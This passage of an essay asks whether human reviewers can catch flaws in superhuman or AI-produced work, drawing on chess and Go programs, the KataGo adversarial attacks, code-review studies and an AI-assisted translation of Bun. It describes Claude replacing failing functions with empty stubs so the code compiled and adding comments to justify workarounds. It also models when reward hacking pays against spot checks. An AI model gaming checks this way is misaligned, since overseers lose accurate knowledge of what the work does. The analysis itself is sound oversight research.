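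Reviewers may not need to catch everything. Auditors miss a good deal of fraud, but the risk of discovery still deters people. Whether spot checks would have a similar effect in training depends on how often reviewers recognise each trick. Suppose a trick earns extra reward *g* when reviewers miss it and a penalty *L* when they catch it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, the trick increases reward if (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than *qL*. If reviewers catch it one time in ten, any penalty above 9*g* outweighs the gain, but no penalty is large enough if they never catch it.

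### The single-hose air conditioner

Wentworth thinks consumer goods show how often people miss faults, and his best-known example is the portable air conditioner. A single-hose unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window through the hose. On a hot day, hot outside air then leaks into the house to replace the air that was blown out. A two-hose unit avoids most of this problem because it uses outside air to carry the heat away.

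In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth reports that the top-rated new air conditioner in his Amazon search was a single-hose unit, a design that draws hot air in from outside. It averaged 4.7 stars out of 5, and he found no review that mentioned the hot air. He concludes that markets fix major problems only when buyers notice them. He argues that slower AI progress wouldn't help much because developers can't learn from mistakes they don't see.

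Christiano replied that the loss was only about 25 to 30 percent and that many buyers would reasonably accept it for convenience. His formula uses the indoor temperature *I*, the outdoor temperature *O* and the exhaust temperature *E*. Each unit of exhaust air removes heat in proportion to *E* − *I*, and the outside air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to *O* − *I*. The fraction of the cooling lost is therefore (*O* − *I*)/(*E* − *I*). With 80°F indoors, 90°F outdoors and exhaust at 130°F, this is 10/50, or 20 percent, though he thought the true figure might be nearer 30. He put the part of the loss that buyers overlook at about 10 percent, since they judge a unit mainly by how cool they and the room feel.

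They recorded their predictions before a test. Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), in *Preregistration*, planned to fit a second hose made of cardboard to his own unit and measure how far it kept the room below the outdoor temperature. He expected this difference to be at least 50 percent larger with two hoses, and his median guess was 100 percent. Christiano's estimate implied 33 to 43 percent. The results, which Wentworth published in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, were lower than either of them had predicted:

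| Fan setting | Difference with one hose | Difference with two hoses | Gain from second hose | Gain after subtracting 13.1°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% | 28% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% | 63% |

The last column adjusts for a problem with the measurement. With the air conditioner off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool and the building warmed slowly. The air conditioner therefore didn't cause most of the difference that Wentworth had planned to measure.

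Wentworth's own correction was more favourable to his prediction. He compared indoor temperatures and found that, with the fan on high, the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about twice as much. But he took the unit-off reading in the evening, when it was cooler outside, which exaggerates the ratio. He warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he hadn't planned in advance. Christiano later allowed for humidity and raised his estimate of the loss to between 35 and 40 percent, equivalent to a gain of 54 to 67 percent from a second hose.

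The test didn't measure what buyers notice. Wentworth's main claim, as he put it in *Preregistration*, was that buyers who recognised the problem with one hose wouldn't plausibly go without a second to save so little money. He argued that a second hose would add at most $20 to a unit costing $300 to $500. Critics pointed out that even with one hose the unit had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is enough for most people, and that buyers who want two hoses can already get them. One found only three two-hose models among 694 at a Dutch retailer and took this to mean that the market meets people's needs, since air conditioners there run only a few days a year. But two-hose models would be just as rare if buyers didn't notice the flaw.

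The official US rating gives Wentworth somewhat better support. It puts 80 percent of its weight on a test in which the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so leaking air does little harm. A careful buyer who compares ratings will therefore underestimate the loss on a hot day. Still, the episode is better evidence that a simple machine is hard to evaluate than that buyers choose badly, because Wentworth and Christiano both mispredicted the number they had agreed to measure, even with a formula, a working unit and thermometers.

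In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth writes that his views on AI differ from Christiano's mainly on how easy it is to verify work. He expects that research would reveal faults he had missed in most of the goods in his house, and that people who delegate alignment research to AI will miss faults in the same way. Commenters objected that Christiano had claimed only that checking is easier than doing, and that finding the flaws in a fridge is still easier than building a better one. That is probably true, but a person can still buy a bad fridge even if judging one is easier than building one.

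The table sorts some of these tasks by how much a reviewer can establish and at what cost.

| Type of task | Example | What a reviewer can check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Completed sudoku | Clues, rows, columns and boxes | Ruling out a second solution to a very large puzzle |
| Cheap to check | Factor of a large number | Whether it divides the number exactly | Nothing, if the question is only whether it is a factor |
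| Cheap to check | Reported software bug | Whether the program fails on the given input | Ruling out other bugs |
| Costly to check | Sum of two 900-digit numbers | Every digit | Checking takes about as long as adding |
| Costly to check | Factual essay | Each factual statement | Checking can take longer than writing |
| Costly to check | New diet | Its effects on many people | The study takes years |
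| Checkable only for some properties | Large website | Whether its visible features work | Ruling out a way for an attacker to get in |
| Checkable only for some properties | Cipher | Whether it resists known attacks | Ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Checkable only for some properties | Portable air conditioner | Whether the room feels cool | Measuring how much cooling leaking air undoes |

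## What do superhuman game moves that experts took for mistakes show?

Chess and Go programs have played better than any human for years, so there is a long record of experts judging a stronger player's moves. When an expert calls a move a mistake, the rest of the game and its result provide some evidence about whether the expert was right.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, and won four. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. In the second game, AlphaGo played black and made a "shoulder hit" at move 37, which means it placed its stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side nearer the centre. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the right edge and AlphaGo's was on the fifth.

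Go players had long considered the third and fourth lines the efficient places to claim territory. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take the ground underneath it, which seemed too much to give away. *Move 37*, by letranconghung, quotes Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, as saying "It's not a human move." Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. In Google Arts & Culture's account, one of them said "I think we're seeing an original move" and rechecked his screens in case there was an error.

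AlphaGo included a neural network trained on records of human games to predict what an expert would play. According to Gigaom, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose move 37. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the move. AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations and estimated who would win from each, and move 37 did well enough in that search for the program to play it.

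Lee Sedol spent 15 minutes on his reply to AlphaGo's move 37, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017), and later called the move "creative and beautiful". Google DeepMind says the move proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

AlphaGo won the game, but that is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo won three other games in the match and might have won this one with a conventional move. A proper test would involve many games from the same position, half with move 37 and half with the best conventional alternative. If the move raised the chance of winning from 60 to 65 percent, about 1,500 games of each kind would be needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Two programs can play that many games, but the experts who changed their minds in 2016 had seen only one and already knew the result.

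In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, some of its moves looked like mistakes and were mistakes. Demis Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that an early move in the fifth game looked like a mistake but could have been an effective new idea, and that commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead.

The commentators doubted move 37, which was a good move. If people had trained AlphaGo by rating its moves, they would probably have rated this one poorly, and AlphaGo would have learned to avoid it and become a weaker player. The risk argument is about the opposite error, in which reviewers approve bad work.

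### Perfect play that nobody can explain

Perfect play is now known for chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Endgame tablebases are databases that list the correct result of each of these positions. A computer builds a tablebase by working backwards. It starts with every checkmate position, then finds the positions from which a player can force one of those, and continues until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws.

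The longest wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves. Long stretches of play seem aimless, and grandmasters who replay the moves can't explain what most of them achieve. A grandmaster reviewing such a game without the tablebase would be very unlikely to spot a move that gave up the win.

People can still check a tablebase without understanding the play. If it lists a position as a win in *n* moves, the winning side must have a move that either gives checkmate or leaves the opponent only replies that lead to wins in at most *n* − 1 moves. A programmer can have a computer check every entry against this rule, but still has to trust the rule, the list of legal moves and the computer.

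That check covers only the rules the programmer wrote down. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A tablebase that ignores this rule will pass the check, even though it lists some wins that a real opponent could turn into draws.

People can also learn some of this play. A king and queen usually beat a king and rook, and with perfect play it never takes more than 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. In the 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could do it within 50 moves against a computer that defended perfectly, but he failed. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again and won the rook on the 50th move.

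### A bug that looked like depth

Experts can also mistake a blunder for a brilliant move. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue played a very odd move. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built the machine, said in a programme carried by UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue was already losing and had been calculating the move that would prolong the game the most, but at the last second it switched to a completely different one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports a designer's explanation that a glitch had stopped the computer from selecting any move it had analysed, so it played one at random.

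The author Nate Silver has argued that this move shook Kasparov's confidence and convinced him that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd, 2015). Boyd adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play.

In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that left Kasparov with no counterattack. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov as saying after the match that the machine was "showing a very human sense of danger". He suspected that a person had intervened. This strong move is easy to confuse with the random move. Klint Finley, reporting on Silver's book, attributed the strong move to the bug, but Campbell places the bug in the first game.

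The end of the second game is a clearer example of an expert accepting bad work. One of Deep Blue's last moves put its king on the wrong square, which would have let Kasparov draw by perpetual check. He missed this and resigned, and friends told him about the draw the next morning. He may have been tired, or he may have assumed that a machine playing so well wouldn't leave him a way out.

### The hole in KataGo

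Those errors affected a single match. KataGo, a free Go program that enthusiasts and professionals have used for practice and analysis since 2019, had a much larger fault that people could exploit repeatedly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's neural network to predict its moves.

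The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are hopeless and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo used count every stone left on the board. The adversary left some hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, so that territory didn't count. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing moves from its network alone. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

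The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program. This one leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

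As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these faults before, despite years of public use. Strong players rarely create such positions, so people had little chance to notice the faults during ordinary games.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to a repaired version that used only a little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried stronger repairs of their own. The table gives the amount of search as the number of "visits" KataGo makes per move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for one of the versions they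 attacked.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of this training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
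| May 2024, further training | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and KataGo used different amounts of search. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour on good home equipment.

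The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones in a sequence that depends on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In each of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on, but the separately trained adversary beat it 81 percent of the time. Training that adversary used less than 5 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too.

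Most of these attacks are small variations on the first, much as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. Tseng and colleagues say that people find all the variations about equally easy to defend against, but training on one version gave KataGo little protection against the next. Anyone who tested the repaired program only with the original attack would have concluded that the problem was solved. This is evidence that developers cannot safely assume training has removed a fault, at least when something is searching for new ways to exploit it.

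The episode also gives the other side some support. Nobody needed new concepts to recognise the fault once an adversary had exposed it, and amateurs can learn to see the ring. People had lacked a way to search through enough strange games, and a second AI system supplied it. The researchers could tell at once whether each attack worked, because the adversary either won or lost.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero's moves

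A player who is shown an AlphaZero move may still not understand it. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans didn't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

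They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, which means it would score about 61 percent against the other. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the activity at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activity at the same step of a rejected line, they looked for the simplest *v* for which

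*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step.

A direction that satisfies this condition is at least as strongly present throughout the chosen plan as in the rejected one. The inequality was reversed to find concepts that a plan avoids.

Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied, and kept the concept only if training on example positions helped that version with new ones. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those concepts consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts.

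In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles built around three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a verbal explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
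| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. Although the detour looks pointless, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, and the sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved. The grandmaster called another plan based on the same concept "not natural". On puzzles about that concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four to two of four.

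The teaching seems to have removed a conceptual barrier. The grandmasters could see the position and knew the rules, but their principles led them to other moves. The experiment doesn't fully rule out a time barrier, since nobody tested whether they would have done as well with extra hours and no teaching. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the lessons may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They call the study a proof of concept. They kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the study gives little evidence about whether people could learn the rest.

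For an overseer, the main weakness is that a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Higher scores therefore show that the players got better at predicting AlphaZero, which is useful if AlphaZero is right. If AlphaZero misjudged one of these positions, as KataGo did with some Go positions, a grandmaster who learned to make the same mistake would have scored a point.

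### What a final score settles

Chess players can check AlphaZero's general strength without understanding its concepts, because it wins. Without that test, they would struggle to judge how strong it is. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines people in 1970 measuring chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades and then failed in the late 1990s, as programs began to win with moves that grandmasters wouldn't play. Even a grandmaster who played against a modern program might not be able to tell whether it was slightly or vastly better than a human. People measure the difference by having programs play each other.

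Manheim points out that this works only where systems can compete. His example is an AI system that detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. The detection counts as an error when it is scored against the doctors' labels. The patient's later diagnosis could show that the system was right, but only if someone goes back and checks.

Winning is also all that developers want from a Go program's play, so a winning move can't turn out years later to have caused harm they overlooked. The closest thing to a perverse outcome in these examples is the adversary that won because hopeless stones stayed on the board. Players could see the problem immediately because they knew what the score was meant to measure. Games are also easy to repeat, so researchers could play a thousand of them to measure a fault, while a government choosing an economic strategy gets one attempt and has no agreed way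 to score the result.

Even under these favourable conditions, a serious fault in KataGo went unnoticed for years. Its results correctly showed that it could beat its usual opponents, but nobody knew how it would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses until Wang and colleagues built one.

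## How well does human code review find subtle defects in large software?

A large program can also work well for years and still fail badly in conditions nobody has tried. But people usually read software before anyone relies on it, which they don't do with a Go program's moves. At most software companies, programmers submit their code changes to a colleague for approval. Researchers have studied this practice, known as code review, since the 1970s, and have good evidence about what competent reviewers find and some evidence about what those reviewers miss.

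### What a reviewer can see

The reviewer opens the proposed change in a tool that shows the old and new code side by side, along with the author's description. They read the changed lines, ask questions, request corrections and eventually approve the change, which then becomes part of the main program.

Some defects are hard to see in code review because they depend on something that isn't on the screen. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives several examples from Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. One line of the new version set a block size to a placeholder value of 64, where the original used 2,048. The line looks harmless, but because of how code elsewhere used that number, Bun could now hold only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects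 needed more.

Timing causes similar problems. Another part of the translation called a library to close a connection, then released the connection's memory. Each step looks correct, but the library finishes closing the connection a moment later and would still be using that memory. Other defects appear only with rare inputs. The translated Bun crashed on text in the UTF-16 format if it had an odd number of bytes, which valid UTF-16 never has.

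An AI reviewer caught the timing error before Sumner accepted the code, but the other two got through. A human reviewer could have caught all three only by stopping at those few lines out of a million and looking up how the library behaves or tracing where the program uses the number.

### What reviewers find in practice

The most useful figure for an overseer is the miss rate, the share of flawed work that reviewers approve. Calculating it requires a complete list of the flaws, which nobody has for ordinary software. Most studies therefore count the defects that reviewers found.

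In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal method of code review called inspection. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, by Bacchelli and Bird, summarises it as line-by-line group review in long meetings. In one of Fagan's examples, a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 82 percent of the known errors, and testing found the rest. The true share was lower if some errors remained undiscovered, and the program was tiny by modern standards. Most organisations have since given up such meetings because they take too long.

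Smart Bear, a company that sells review software, studied the lighter kind of review that replaced formal inspections. For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used its product to review every change to a conferencing system, a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. According to the company's summary on CM Crossroads, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when they had more than about 200 lines to read, or when they read quickly. Smart Bear recommends reading at most 400 lines at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that people reading faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably aren't looking at the code at all. The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, though a few very large reviews may have raised that average considerably.

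The recommendations are plausible, but the study doesn't establish them. Long changes may contain fewer defects per line, for instance because much of the code is repetitive, and nobody counted the defects that reviewers missed. Conley, a blogger who read the full study, notes that it defined a defect as any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, which would include a better variable name.

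In about 15 percent of the reviews in the Cisco study, the programmer had added notes to guide the reviewer, and those reviews found hardly any defects. Either the programmers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first possibility, because reviewers often disputed the notes. This is somewhat reassuring for people who review AI work, which usually comes with a fluent explanation, but an AI system won't necessarily correct its own mistakes while writing one.

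At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44 percent of the programmers. But only 78 of the comments, or 14 percent, concerned defects, while twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. Of these 78, 65 were about logic errors, mostly simple ones, and five were about security. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, similarly found that 75 percent of the defects reviewers reported did not affect the software's visible behavior.

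Bacchelli and Bird's interviews suggest that few review comments are about defects because reviewers often don't understand the change well enough to find deeper problems. The code could also simply have few defects. Programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other purpose of review. Some 91 percent said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and one admitted that even with the extra time, the understanding "isn't very deep".

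### Code with known flaws

Researchers can directly measure how many defects reviewers miss by giving them code with known flaws. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker can exploit. None found all seven. The dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities* describes the reviewers' overall effectiveness as low and very uneven, and finds that neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the better scores may reflect a greater willingness to flag code as suspicious.

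These developers at least knew that they were looking for security problems. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers don't know. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines that contained one of two planted vulnerabilities. In one version, the program inserted the user's input directly into a database command, so an attacker could add a command of their own. Textbooks describe this attack, called SQL injection. In the other version, an employee could buy a negative number of vacation days and receive money for them. Participants noticed the SQL injection flaw much more often.

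Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Many found it, which suggests that they had the knowledge but hadn't been thinking about security. The other 60 missed it again. Some may not have tried very hard in an online experiment, but others probably lacked the knowledge, even though each of the two flaws can be explained in a few sentences.

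Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded that review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, which contradicted earlier findings that more reviewers make code safer. By their account, *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1 percent of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws.

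### Heartbleed and older errors

In 2014, researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found a serious error in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. A feature called the heartbeat lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message to return. The sender also states how long the message is, and OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

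One of OpenSSL's main developers reviewed the code containing the Heartbleed bug before it was added at the end of 2011. Although anyone could read the code, the bug survived in released versions for two years. Programmers had known for decades to check lengths supplied by outside users, so recognising the mistake required no new idea, and fixing it took only a few lines. But the project had hundreds of thousands of lines of code and very few people working on it.

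Other errors have lasted much longer. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. FFmpeg's decoder handles each frame in sections called slices. It records which slice each part of the picture belongs to, and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". An ordinary frame has only a few slices, but an attacker can build one with so many that a real slice gets the reserved number, and the decoder then writes outside its own memory. Anthropic traced the underlying mistake to 2003. It became dangerous only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it, so a reviewer of that change would have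 needed to notice an assumption made seven years earlier.

These discoveries show that reviewers can miss faults in important code for decades, but not how often they miss faults in general. Errors that old are the ones everyone missed, and nobody has a comparable list of the errors that reviewers caught before release. At first, outsiders could check only a few of Anthropic's claims, because most of the vulnerabilities it reported were still unpatched and it withheld their details. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg developers understood the problems once they had the reports, and fixed them.

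### More changes than reviewers can read

People wrote most of that code without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI.

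| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Early 2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | Early 2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold, as their share rose from 11 to 32 percent and the total number of changes tripled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. There were too many changes for the available reviewers, who don't seem to have been especially lax with AI code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9 percent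 more comments.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that the measure could miss defects, security incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. A reversal also requires somebody to notice a problem, so the heartbeat code would have looked fine by this measure for two years.

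Human review may have declined less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and that share held steady. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may be responsible for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, finds that most of the changes people made with AI help in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. When people do review AI code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code.

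### A million lines in 11 days

Sumner's translation of Bun was much too large for anyone to review by reading. The original had 535,496 lines, and the change he accepted added just over a million. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days, writing 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need more than three hours to review one minute of that output, and about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to review the whole change. Sumner, who supervised the job alone, works for Anthropic and so has an interest in presenting it as a success.

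Sumner read a good deal of the code but spent most of his effort supervising the process. At least two other copies of Claude checked each piece of code. They saw only the change and had instructions to find reasons it was wrong. When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. Claude had also begun adding suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds, and Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any code that needed such a comment. He reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people notice and correct such problems. But it was an easy case, because the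 empty functions would have failed the next stage of testing even if Sumner hadn't seen them.

### What tests, fuzzing and staged release add

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million comparisons, and the translation didn't affect it because it was in a third language. Sumner accepted the new version only after it passed every test on every platform. Testing runs the changed code together with all the distant code it depends on, so it can catch defects that look fine to a reader. But it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

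The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and then broke. One appeared only in the version built for users, because Rust leaves certain internal checks out of that version, and one of those checks contained a step the program needed. In Zig, a nearly identical line had always carried out the step, so even a reader who compared the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have missed the difference.

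Fuzzing extends testing to inputs that nobody thought of. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It often creates them by altering earlier inputs, keeping those that reach new parts of the code. It watches for crashes and forbidden uses of memory, so nobody has to specify the correct output for each input. Since the translation, fuzzers have done 100 billion runs of the parts of Bun that interpret files, which has led to about 15 proposed fixes. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a free fuzzer, combined with a tool that detects memory errors, could find Heartbleed within hours.

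A fuzzer usually can't detect a wrong answer if the program keeps running normally. It may also never produce an input that triggers the defect. Anthropic says that automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the fault, presumably because none of them built a frame with enough slices.

Developers can also release a new version to a few users first and watch for trouble. This exposes the program to combinations of machines, files and habits that no tester would think of. Sumner's team offered the new Bun as a preview, and in June Anthropic began using it in its programming tool, Claude Code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the switch. That is good evidence that the program doesn't often crash, but weaker evidence that it is secure,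 because users rarely notice when someone steals their data. An attack using Heartbleed, for example, left no unusual entries in a server's ordinary logs.

Reading code finds some defects that running the program doesn't. Finifter compared methods on several versions of one web application and concluded that manual review was more effective than testing the application from outside, but that each method was better at finding different kinds of vulnerability.

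The defects most likely to go undetected look like ordinary code, need an unusual combination of conditions to occur and cause no visible problems when they do. A misunderstanding can also be missed if the code and its tests share it. If a programmer misreads a tax rule and bases both the program and its tests on that misreading, the program will pass. A reviewer who trusts the programmer's description will approve it, and customers may pay the wrong amount for years without noticing.

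### Time or concepts?

Reviewers miss software defects mostly because they lack time rather than concepts. People understood all of these defects once someone had pointed them out, and many took only a few lines to repair. Some of the 60 people out of 146 who missed the planted flaw even after a warning probably did lack the concepts to find it, but an organisation can usually find someone who has them. If five people were picked at random from the 146, the chance that all five would miss the flaw is only about 1 percent. That assumes all five know there is a flaw somewhere in 140 lines. No company could afford to check a million lines that way, though AI systems trained to criticise code might make it affordable if their judgement is good enough.

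The record of known defects can't rule out that some defects are beyond human understanding, because a defect is recorded only after somebody has understood it. The recorded defects were also accidents, whereas training that rewards an AI for approved code could favour the faults that reviewers miss.

Bun was also an unusually favourable case because its reviewers could compare the new program with the old one. The old program and its tests served as a specification, an exact statement of what the new program had to do. A new product has no predecessor, so someone has to decide what it should do before anyone can test whether it works. Even formal verification, in which a computer checks a program against a specification in a formal language, requires someone to write that specification correctly first.

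## Can mathematicians check proofs that they cannot follow?

Mathematicians have a better chance than most reviewers of checking work they can't follow, because a theorem's statement specifies exactly what the proof must establish. Developers of a new program usually lack such an exact statement of what it has to achieve. Mathematicians were trying to check proofs they couldn't follow long before AI systems wrote proofs.

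### Proofs that nobody can survey

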